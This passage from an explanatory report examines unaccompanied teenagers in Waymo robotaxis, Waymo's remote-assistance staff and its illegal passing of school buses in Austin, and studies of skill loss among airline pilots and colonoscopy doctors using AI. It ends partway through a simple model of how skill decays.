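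Three weeks later, Baker's (2026) *Track 1A Decision*, a commissioner's proposal for settling other parts of the industry-wide proceeding, left unaccompanied minors to a later decision. In early December, Waymo still did not list any place in California where teenagers could ride alone. Final briefs on the union's complaint could be filed until 23 December, and a decision was due within 60 days of the case closing, which would be by late February 2027 if the schedule held.

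Regulation may also have pushed some families towards robotaxis. According to Claims Journal, Uber ended its service for teenagers in California after the commission began requiring fingerprint checks for every driver who carried unaccompanied minors. The requirement protects children from dangerous drivers, but families lost a legal alternative to robotaxis as a result. Nobody has shown how many of Uber's young customers turned to Waymo.

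### What a chauffeur does besides driving

Parents who drive their children do several jobs besides driving, often without thinking of them as jobs. Waymo divides these among the child, the software, the support staff and the parent, who is not in the car.

| Task | An adult at the wheel | A driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | Checks before setting off | Waymo's rules require them, so the teenager has to make sure |
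| Distress | Can hear crying, an argument or an unusual silence | The child calls for help, or support staff notice a problem |
| Drop-off | Judges the traffic, the light and who is nearby, and can wait until someone opens the door | Software finds a place to stop and the rider can ask for another |
| Emergency | Decides whether to stay in the car, calls for help and comforts the child | Support staff advise from a distance, and the rider can decide to get out |

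A 17-year-old can manage most of this. It is harder for a 13-year-old with three friends, who may not want to be the one telling the others to buckle up. Waymo has a written rule that they must, but an adult driver could refuse to start the car until everyone had buckled up.

Distress is harder to deal with from a distance because the child may not report it. Waymo's software alerts support staff when a trip is interrupted, and an agent then contacts the rider. The in-car screen also has a button for urgent help. But a girl who has just left a party in tears may ride home without interruption and never press the button, and a parent following the car on a map will see only its progress.

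Knoll reports that lines of traffic cones and an assistant principal waving cars through at a school can confuse Waymo's software, so experienced riders get out nearby and walk. This may be sensible for a teenager, but it leaves the child partly responsible for judging where it is safe to get out, amid the same kind of traffic in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in Santa Monica. The tracking link follows the car, so a parent can see that the trip has ended but not whether the child has reached the building.

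If a Waymo can't continue, the company tells passengers to stay seated with their belts fastened, but they may use their own judgement and leave. This is reasonable for an adult, but a 13-year-old in a stopped car on an unfamiliar street at night may not know how to decide whether to stay or leave. The quality of the advice the child gets then depends on how fast an agent answers and how much the agent can see.

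Parents could still arrange for someone to do most of these jobs. A neighbour can meet the car, or the child can stay on the phone. These arrangements use up some of the time the robotaxi saved, and a family that has had fifty smooth rides may stop making them.

### Two 15-year-olds and the police

An adult driver would normally also deal with misbehaviour. In July 2026, *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) described two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking alcohol and firing toy guns from a Waymo. The company disabled the car and alerted the police.

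A parent at the wheel would probably have pulled over, taken away the toys and had an unpleasant conversation with the teenagers. Company staff watching from elsewhere can only speak to the riders, stop the car or call someone. If they can't tell whether a gun is real, calling the police is easy to defend, because people outside the car may be in danger. But the call is also dangerous, because it brings armed officers to two drunk teenagers holding what look like weapons. Ringing the parents first might be better when staff are sure that the guns are toys, but the delay could be disastrous if they are wrong.

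Cameras make any such response possible, and teenagers know about them. Luca Mchedlishvili, a 14-year-old in Beverly Hills, told Knoll that if you try something in a Waymo, it's as if they catch you. Some parents will find the cameras reassuring. But they also let the company supervise a teenager who is away from their parents, and it may report what it sees to the police as well as to the family.

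Stricter enforcement of California's age rule would probably increase this surveillance, because Waymo would have to observe adults as well as children on camera to find unaccompanied minors. An adult who looks young might have to prove their age to ride home. Regulators can limit how long the company keeps the recordings and who may see them, but it would still have to observe every passenger.

Responsibility is also less clear than when a parent drives. The parent gave permission, the teenager broke the rules, and the company controlled the car and chose when to stop it. Waymo can assign duties to each party in its terms, but those terms don't settle who should look after a 15-year-old on the pavement after the car has stopped. A family would do well to ask about this before the first ride.

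### What parents say and what they do

Parents' survey answers may be a poor guide to what they will do. In *Why People Are Not Willing to Let Their Children Ride in Driverless School Buses*, Anania, Rice and colleagues (2018) compared Americans and Indians and found people less willing to put a child on a driverless bus than on one with a human driver. The question was hypothetical because the participants had no such bus to use. A school bus full of children also differs from a taxi that one teenager books.

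Mancuso faced a different choice that November evening. She could send her daughter in a Waymo, find two hours that neither parent had, or tell the girl to stay at home. A parent could sincerely reject driverless cars in a survey and still book one under that pressure. Another parent may approve of the idea but never use it because the fare is too high or a grandparent lives nearby.

Commercial research has similar limits. Before launching teen accounts, Waymo asked customers about monthly subscriptions, including one with automatic trip sharing. Claims Journal reports that the company launched the accounts without subscriptions or automatic sharing. Waymo later made tracking automatic, which suggests that parents wanted it, but competition with Uber would also explain the change.

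The gradual launch of teen accounts lets researchers run better studies. They could question parents in a city before the accounts arrive and then follow what those families do, including the ones who never sign up. They could also compare children just below and just above 13, who are similar in most ways, though only the older ones can ride alone. They could record how the children travelled before, which matters more for dependence than whether their parents approve of robotaxis.

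### From walking to being driven

Whether a ride adds to a child's independence depends on what it replaces. Crystal Whitlatch of Phoenix cannot get a driving licence because she has epilepsy. Her daughter Mikaylee told Waymo that she used to miss things when she had no lift. The robotaxi lets Mikaylee make more trips and rely less on relatives. Waymo chose this story for its launch announcement, but the benefit it describes is plausible and considerable.

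In Beverly Hills, 14-year-old Joshua Levy was about to take a Waymo instead of his usual 40-minute walk home. The ride saves him time, but he gives up exercise and some practice at crossing roads and finding his way. If the Waymo had replaced a lift from his mother, he would have lost almost none of that and might have gained a little practice, because he would have had to book the car, find it and decide where to get out. Driverless rides could therefore help or harm a child's skills, depending on what they replace, so the effect can't be judged from the number of rides teenagers take.

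British children had already lost much of this practice before anyone could hire a driverless car. *One False Move* (Hillman, Adams and Whitelegg, 1990) compared surveys of English schoolchildren from 1971 and 1990. Over that period, the share of seven- and eight-year-olds who travelled to school without an adult fell from 80 per cent to 9 per cent.

In *Children's Independent Mobility*, Shaw, Watson and colleagues (2013) found that the share of parents in England who let their primary-school children come home from school alone fell from 86 per cent in 1971 to 35 per cent in 1990, then more slowly to 25 per cent in 2010. These figures are higher than Hillman's for 1990 partly because they include older children and measure permission rather than actual trips. In Germany, about three-quarters of primary-school children still had permission in 2010, so parents in a rich country with many cars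 do not have to escort their children.

Hillman and his colleagues argued that falling numbers of child deaths on the roads did not prove that the roads had become safer, because parents had responded to the danger by keeping children away from it. This prevented deaths, but children lost freedom and parents had to spend time escorting them. Each family that switched to driving also put another car outside the school, which gave the families who still walked more reason to stop.

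Robotaxis could restart that cycle among teenagers, who are old enough to have regained some freedom to travel alone. If many families replace walks and bus trips with rides, there will be more traffic at the school gate, including cars that arrive or leave empty. But streets would be safer to walk along if most cars kept to the speed limit and braked early, and parents might then let younger children out. Which effect is larger will depend partly on how many of the new rides replace lifts from parents, since those trips already put a car on the road.

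On Hillman's measure, a 13-year-old in a robotaxi is travelling independently, because no adult is there. But on a normal day the teenager makes few of the decisions that a child walking to school in 1971 had to make, such as when to cross and what to do if the usual way was blocked. The British surveys didn't test whether children who were always driven became worse at these decisions, so never-skilling is a reasonable worry here but not an established effect.

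Families can limit the loss without giving up the rides. The daughter of the anonymous San Francisco mother got home by public transport when she couldn't book a Waymo during the December 2025 blackout, although it took her an hour and a half. A teenager who takes the bus once a week would be better prepared to do the same, and the parents would find out whether the child can manage the trip before it becomes necessary.

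## Remote staff and the Austin school-bus violations

When nobody in a driverless car can drive it, the only people who can still influence its driving may be in an office a thousand miles away. Most of them provide what SAE calls remote assistance, which means giving information or advice to a car that is driving itself. In remote driving, by contrast, a person controls the steering and brakes from a distance. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a query to a remote agent. The agent gave a wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding.

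### When a car asks for help

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent seven companies questions about their remote staff. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published their replies. Waymo wrote that its software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if the car could confidently proceed without it. The request goes to an available agent with the right certification. After answering, the agent returns to a pool and takes the next request, which may come from a different car.

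The exchange takes seconds on average. The car keeps driving itself during that time, and Waymo says the software usually resolves the question before the agent answers. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the cabin is empty or clean. In others, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says its staff can see and hear what the car's sensors detect and view the car's planned actions. Waymo's reply gives less detail about what information its agents receive.

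Waymo's software makes the final driving decision. Waymo describes a case in which a remote agent suggested a route and the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross it. The company says it has never used remote driving. Specially trained agents can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February none had done so outside training. Tesla gives its remote staff more control. They can change a car's path and, as a last resort, drive it remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

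Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the company's agents do not continuously monitor any car. About 70 agents were on duty at a time in February, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles a week. That is one agent for every 43 cars, which together drove about 340 miles each hour. If cars asked for help once every ten miles, each agent would get a request about every 106 seconds, or every 18 minutes or just under if cars asked once every hundred miles.

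Nobody outside the company can tell which is closer, because Waymo treats the frequency of requests as a trade secret. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often staff step in. Waymo argues that outsiders would learn little about its cars from the raw number, since the software resolves most requests on its own. That is a fair objection to using the number as a measure of autonomy, but it would still help outsiders judge how busy the agents are and whether they could cope if a blackout made many cars request help at once.

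### The bus on East Oltorf Street

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the Austin incident. At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. The road has two through-lanes in each direction and no median. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and stay stopped.

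An empty Waymo heading east was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. The car behind the Waymo did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

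The other five broke the same rule without advice from Michigan, so the average driver on that street was hardly a better guide to the law. But the Waymo had already stopped, as the law required, and might have stayed there if it had not requested advice or had not followed it.

### Violations before and after the recall

By then federal regulators had been investigating Waymo's behaviour around school buses for three months. The inquiry began after a news report showed a Waymo passing a stopped bus in Atlanta (NHTSA, 2025).

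| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A Waymo passes a stopped school bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its inquiry |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs corrected software |
| 20 November | Austin's school district asks Waymo to pause during school-bus hours |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars |
| 11, 13 and 19 December | Three more violations in Austin |
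| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Two more, including the one on East Oltorf Street |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens its inquiry |
| 25 March | Another reported violation in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a new inquiry into whether the recall worked |

Waymo explained the original fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release that reached much of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and moved off to let it through. The corrected software prioritized staying stopped while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

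Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin district had counted 19 violations by 20 November, so the fault may not explain all of them. The recall report doesn't mention remote assistance. Correcting how much weight cars give to holding up a bus would not necessarily stop them from acting on a wrong answer from remote staff about its lights.

The district's lawyer demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5.20 to 9.30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cars would have been off the road for just over eight hours each school day, including both rush hours. Four days later Tanya Topka, who heads defect investigations at NHTSA, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had paused operations or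 planned to, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo recalled the software but would not suspend service. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the district as saying Waymo "refused to cease operations". By then the district knew of 20 violations, and Atlanta's public schools knew of six. No human driver could give a guarantee, but the district had reason to doubt Waymo's assurances. Five of the violations in the district came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that the updates were in place, though installation continued until the 17th.

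In early December the district lent Waymo seven school buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. More violations followed, and by mid-January the district had counted 24 in total.

It is hard to say whether Waymo was worse than human drivers. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) reports that the district had issued more than 7,000 citations to all vehicles, so Waymo's 24 were about 0.3 per cent of the total. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, said that about 98 per cent of drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. But Waymo is the registered owner of a whole fleet, which encounters far more school buses than one commuter does. A fair comparison would need the rate of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, for Waymo and for other drivers.

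Waymo says it handles thousands of school-bus encounters a week and performs better around them than humans do (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). This may be true, since Education Week (2026) cites a survey-based estimate that human drivers commit 42 million school-bus violations a year across the United States. Waymo's repeated violations are still concerning, because the company can change the software in every car and had said it had done so.

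Both federal inquiries remain open in some form. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA's new recall query covers 2,895 cars and will examine whether the software fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the query replaces the 2025 inquiry and is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA could still seek a new or wider recall.

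Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it. All of Austin's school buses have cameras, so an autumn without citations there would be better evidence than one in a city without bus cameras.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the Austin incidents. When it opened the inquiry, it expected to finish in 12 to 14 months, or by early 2027. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, note that the agency cannot enforce safety rules, though companies usually adopt its recommendations.

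### A wrong answer to a narrow question

The Michigan agent joined only after the car had stopped and had to answer one question about a street in another state. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the agent was distracted, as the operator in Tempe was.

The question also combined two questions, so "no" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. The NTSB has not said which the agent meant, what images the agent saw or whether the agent could have answered "I can't tell". A passing car may have blocked the view, or the agent may have seen other traffic driving past and assumed that the signals were off. The agent may also have pressed the wrong button. Each possibility calls for a different remedy. More training, for example, would do little about a blocked view.

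Waymo's system also had to decide how much weight to give the answer. Suppose that, on the car's own evidence, the chance that the bus's signals are active is $p$, and that agents answer wrongly a share $e$ of the time, whichever answer is right. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{No}) = \frac{pe}{pe + (1-p)(1-e)}$$

In an invented example, remote agents are wrong 2 per cent of the time. If the car initially puts the chance that the bus's signals are on at 50 per cent, an agent's "No" lowers it to 2 per cent. If the car starts at 95 per cent, the same answer lowers it only to 28 per cent. Nobody outside Waymo knows what probability the car actually assigned, but the example shows why a reliable agent's answer should not always override strong evidence from the car's sensors.

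The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in severity, since a car that waits for a bus with its signals off loses a little time and annoys the driver behind, while one that passes a bus with its signals on may hit a child. Designers could therefore require stronger evidence for moving off than for staying put, for instance by asking a second agent when the first one contradicts the sensors. If the agents' errors were independent, two "No" answers would reduce the 28 per cent to about 0.8 per cent. But two people looking at the same poor image might make the same mistake, so it could be safer to wait until the arms fold.

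### Whether remote staff check the car

Remote staff can check a driverless car only if they can notice mistakes that its software has missed. Waymo's agents are poorly placed to do this because they see a situation only when the software sends them a request. In the fault that led to the recall, cars moved off because their software had calculated that they should. When software has high confidence in a wrong decision, it may never send a request. Agents can usefully supply information when the software detects that it needs some, but this is a much weaker form of oversight than watching the car.

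Waymo's safety argument partly reverses the roles, since the software is supposed to check the remote agent's advice. This should work well when the agent recommends a path and the sensors detect a cyclist in it. It works less well when the agent is answering a question the software couldn't resolve, because the software then has less evidence for rejecting the answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators* argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The incident shows that a car can follow bad advice when moving off is illegal but its path looks clear, though one incident can't show how often the safeguard fails.

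The way agents work could also affect how carefully they answer. Waymo measures them on both correctness and speed, which can conflict when an image is unclear. If the software usually resolves the situation before they answer, agents may also come to expect that their answers rarely matter. Researchers have found similar complacency in people monitoring reliable automation, but those people were doing different work, so applying the finding to Waymo's agents is an inference. The company audits logged interactions, retrains agents every six months and suspends the certification of those who make mistakes. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, reviewed the programme in 2025. These measures should catch agents who are often wrong, but they may not catch a question that is easily misunderstood.

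In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Carnegie Mellon safety specialist Philip Koopman writes that the car and its remote assistants have to be safe enough in combination. He thinks the argument over whether staff drive or advise misses the point. On that view, Waymo is responsible for the East Oltorf Street violation whether the error began with the agent or the software. Waymo's crash figures also measure the combination, because its cars had remote staff available throughout, so they cannot show how safe the cars would be if those staff were unreachable or overloaded.

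### Staff abroad and the new rules

At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed that some of the company's remote staff work in the Philippines. Waymo later said that about half of its agents were there and the rest were in Arizona and Michigan. The agents in the Philippines must hold a driving licence recognised there and learn the road rules where the cars operate, but they do not need an American licence. A team based entirely in the United States deals with collisions and the police.

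Markey's office objects to the licences and to the delay in the connection. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at 250 milliseconds for staff abroad and 150 for staff in the United States. *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 35 miles an hour, a car travels about 15 feet in 300 milliseconds, which matters to someone steering it. The report acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

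Neither objection explains what happened in Austin. The agent was in Michigan, the Waymo was stationary, and the bus's stop arms were still out when the car moved off. A delay of a fraction of a second could have made the agent's view slightly out of date, but it is unlikely to have hidden a bus that was there the whole time. Where staff work may matter for security or their knowledge of local rules, but moving every job to the United States would not have prevented this error.

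The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced a federal bill that would set standards for remote staff's locations, qualifications and connection delays, and would require companies to report on their operations. California acted first, adopting standards in April 2026 for remote staff, response times and emergency exclusion zones, which driverless cars must keep out of during an emergency. The state already had training requirements, and Zoox told Markey in March that it met them.

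Response-time standards make sense when a passenger is waiting for help or a firefighter needs a car moved. They would not have prevented the Austin violation, where the agent answered while the bus was still loading. They could make such errors more likely if companies rushed staff through difficult questions to meet them, so regulators would need to measure accuracy as well as speed. Exclusion zones let people outside the company keep cars away from a danger the software may not have recognised, whereas a remote agent has to wait for the car to send a request.

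Remote assistance may be a much larger operation by the time California's Senate Bill 1246 applies in 2028. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to a report that Waymo plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars. At February's ratio, that fleet would need about 465 agents on duty at a time. Waymo expects to need fewer, because its cars send fewer requests for help per mile as the software improves. With fewer agents, each would be responsible for more cars and would presumably see a larger share of unusual cases.

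These agents also bring skills they learned by driving. Waymo requires at least five years with a clean driving record, and Tesla requires three years with a US licence and prefers people who have worked in ride-hailing or similar jobs. Bainbridge described automated plants that relied in the same way on former manual operators. A few hundred agents will be easy to recruit while most adults drive. If driving became rare, companies would have to teach recruits much of what today's recruits already know about roads, as well as how to assist the cars.

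## Pilots and doctors whose skills are used less under automation

Waymo's remote staff bring skills they learned by driving, and nobody knows how long those skills would last if they stopped driving. The best evidence on how automation affects skills comes from airline pilots and doctors who perform colonoscopies. Both groups now share a task with a machine but must still be able to do it alone. Experienced pilots seem to keep their ability to fly by hand but lose some of the thinking skills that go with it. The evidence on doctors is conflicting, and the best-known result may not reflect a loss of skill.

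### Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and works out where to turn, climb and descend. They flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (giving up a landing and climbing away), both with the automation on and with parts of it off.

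The 16 pilots still flew well by hand, though only two said they ever practised with all the aids switched off. On the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from 15 per cent of their assigned speeds when flying entirely by hand, compared with 8 per cent when the autopilot was flying, a difference that could easily be chance. They did worse on the missed approach when they steered by hand but left the automatic throttle on, straying from 38 per cent of their speeds. When they also worked the throttle themselves, they strayed from only 6 per cent. Part of the trouble may therefore have come from mixing manual and automatic control rather than from weak flying skills.

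The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacon and chart, without the computer. All had learned this in training, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But the pilots lost track of where they were and what came next. Four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misjudged where to give up the landing by two nautical miles or more, three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

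The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, and then made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not compare the faulty instrument with the working ones elsewhere in the cockpit. When one altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who had not checked the others. In the hardest test, a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong. All but one pilot followed the false speed until the stall warning went off, a sign that the wings were close to losing lift. Half the pilots had no more than two warnings before they solved the problem, and the rest had between four and 13.

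Every two minutes or so, except during the failures, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds wandered 20 per cent of the time when the computer was navigating and 5 per cent when they did it themselves. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills only if they follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but a correlation among 16 volunteers can't rule out that pilots who were already weaker at navigating paid less attention to it.

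A bigger limitation is that nobody had tested these pilots before their years with automation, or tested a comparison group who flew older aircraft, so the researchers inferred a decline from poor performance on tasks the pilots had once trained for. Some kinds of practice may not help much, since pilots who said their airline's training covered puzzling instrument readings coped no better with the failures than the others did.

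### Which skills fade first

Researchers had found the same difference between manual and mental skills long before modern cockpits. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, doing mental arithmetic and keeping track of where the aircraft was.

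The standard summary of such research is a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, which combined 189 results from 53 articles. They found almost no loss immediately after training and a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without use. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then does worse than about 92 per cent of people did when newly trained. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) notes that the meta-analysis found faster decay in mental tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than in physical ones. A likely reason is that people practise physical skills until they no longer have to think about them, whereas they have to remember the steps of a procedure in order.

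Those figures describe people who had stopped using a skill entirely. Casner's pilots, by contrast, had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, and automation had taken over only parts of their job. A more relevant study for working pilots is Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. Gan and Gan report that recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. So a veteran who has flown little lately may do worse than a junior colleague who flies often. However, the researchers did not assign pilots different amounts of practice, and pilots who fly less may also differ in age or routes.

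### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without consistent readings, the autopilot and automatic throttle switched off, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against a stall. The captain was on a rest break, and the two co-pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand at 35,000 feet, at night, without reliable airspeed readings.

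The pilots could have kept the aircraft flying by holding the nose and engine power roughly where they were. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. The airspeed readings came back within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off.

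The crew lacked a skill they needed, but the BEA found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. The crash is therefore closer to an example of never-skilling than of deskilling, though people often cite it as the latter. Regular hand-flying on the approach to Paris would probably not have taught them the skill, because an aircraft handles differently in the thin air at cruising height.

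The cockpit's design made the stall harder to recognise. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the software treated the reading as invalid and silenced the stall warning, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The two control sticks were not linked, so the other pilot could not feel the co-pilot pulling back. This design might have misled even a well-practised crew, and a clearer warning might have allowed a rusty crew to recover.

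In Casner's simulator, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, so careers spent with automation had not generally erased the basic response. But those pilots were in an experiment and probably expected trouble. Crews of other A330s and A340s had also lost their airspeed readings in cruise and landed safely. Flight 447 is therefore good evidence that a professional crew can fail when it suddenly has to take over, but it doesn't show how much of the failure came from skill lost to automation.

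### Colonoscopy in four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can now mark suspicious growths on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The study compares 795 unassisted examinations from roughly the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed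 them, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The detection rate in these unassisted examinations fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

But in a before-and-after comparison, researchers can mistake the effects of other changes for the effect of AI. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study's second period included 1,382 colonoscopies, with or without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The extra patients may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture, and the reason for referral was unknown in more than a third of the examinations without AI. The researchers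 also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

The results with the AI switched on add to the doubt. In those examinations, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent on their own before the AI was introduced, although this difference could be chance. If the software helps, the rate should have gone up. The doctors may have searched less well even with its help, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. If the patients did have fewer, some of the drop in unassisted detection would have happened without any change in the doctors.

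The decline was also uneven. The five women among the 19 doctors accounted for about two-thirds of it. Their rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, level with the men's. Budzyń and colleagues point out that rates fell furthest at the clinics where they had been highest, which could be regression to the mean, since an unusually good three months is likely to be followed by a more ordinary three. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

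Even if the decline is real, lack of practice is a poor explanation for it. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. They also did 648 unassisted examinations in the second period, not many fewer than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI makes doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would be a change in effort or attention, which might reverse much faster than a lost skill.

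### Results from Norway and Japan

In a Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the percentage of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

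| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The equivalent Polish figure, 0.69, lies outside that range, although the two studies counted different things. Three of the six experienced doctors improved and three got worse. The less experienced group found more polyps while they had the software. Their detection afterwards, adjusted for differences in patients, was about the same as at the start.

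Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when Budzyń's team measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors who expect to have the software back soon may search less carefully without it. If so, the Polish study detected a temporary effect of having AI available, which fits reduced attention better than lost skill.

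The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Doctors estimated the size of the polyps by eye, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also ran for more than three years, and the experience those doctors gained in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. It analysed 4,712 patients at one Japanese centre over three years and found that detection without AI did not decline, but ordinary learning over that period could have masked a small decline.

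Some doctors question whether a decline would be a problem. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, argue that doctors who no longer need to spot every growth may use their attention better, for instance by inspecting more of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend scheduled periods of work with the AI switched off. The Polish trial already had something similar, so if its result is real, unassisted days alone did not prevent the decline. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two of his co-authors wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that proper trials should come next.

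None of this research tests never-skilling, because the Norwegian doctors had all performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper on medical training, adds the possibility of mis-skilling, in which a trainee learns something flawed that passes for real competence. An examiner might catch this by watching the trainee work without the AI and asking them to explain their reasoning.

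### How much skill to keep in reserve

Gan and Gan offer a simple model of practice and decay. They have in mind an organisation whose staff check work with the help of an automated checker and may one day have to manage without it. Let $K_t$ be the staff's skill in period $t$, $q$ the share of it that survives to the next period, and $u_t$ the amount that practice and training add:

$$K_{t+1} = qK_t + u_t$$

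If a tenth of the skill disappears each period, $q$ is 0.9, and practice that adds 0.1 per period keeps skill at 1. With half that practice, skill falls towards 0.5, however high it started.

An organisation can't wait for a failure before it starts training. Suppose the job requires a skill of $K^*$ and new training takes $L$ periods to have any effect. If nothing else adds to skill in the meantime, the staff must start with at least

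$$K_0 = \frac{K^*}{q^{L-1}}$$

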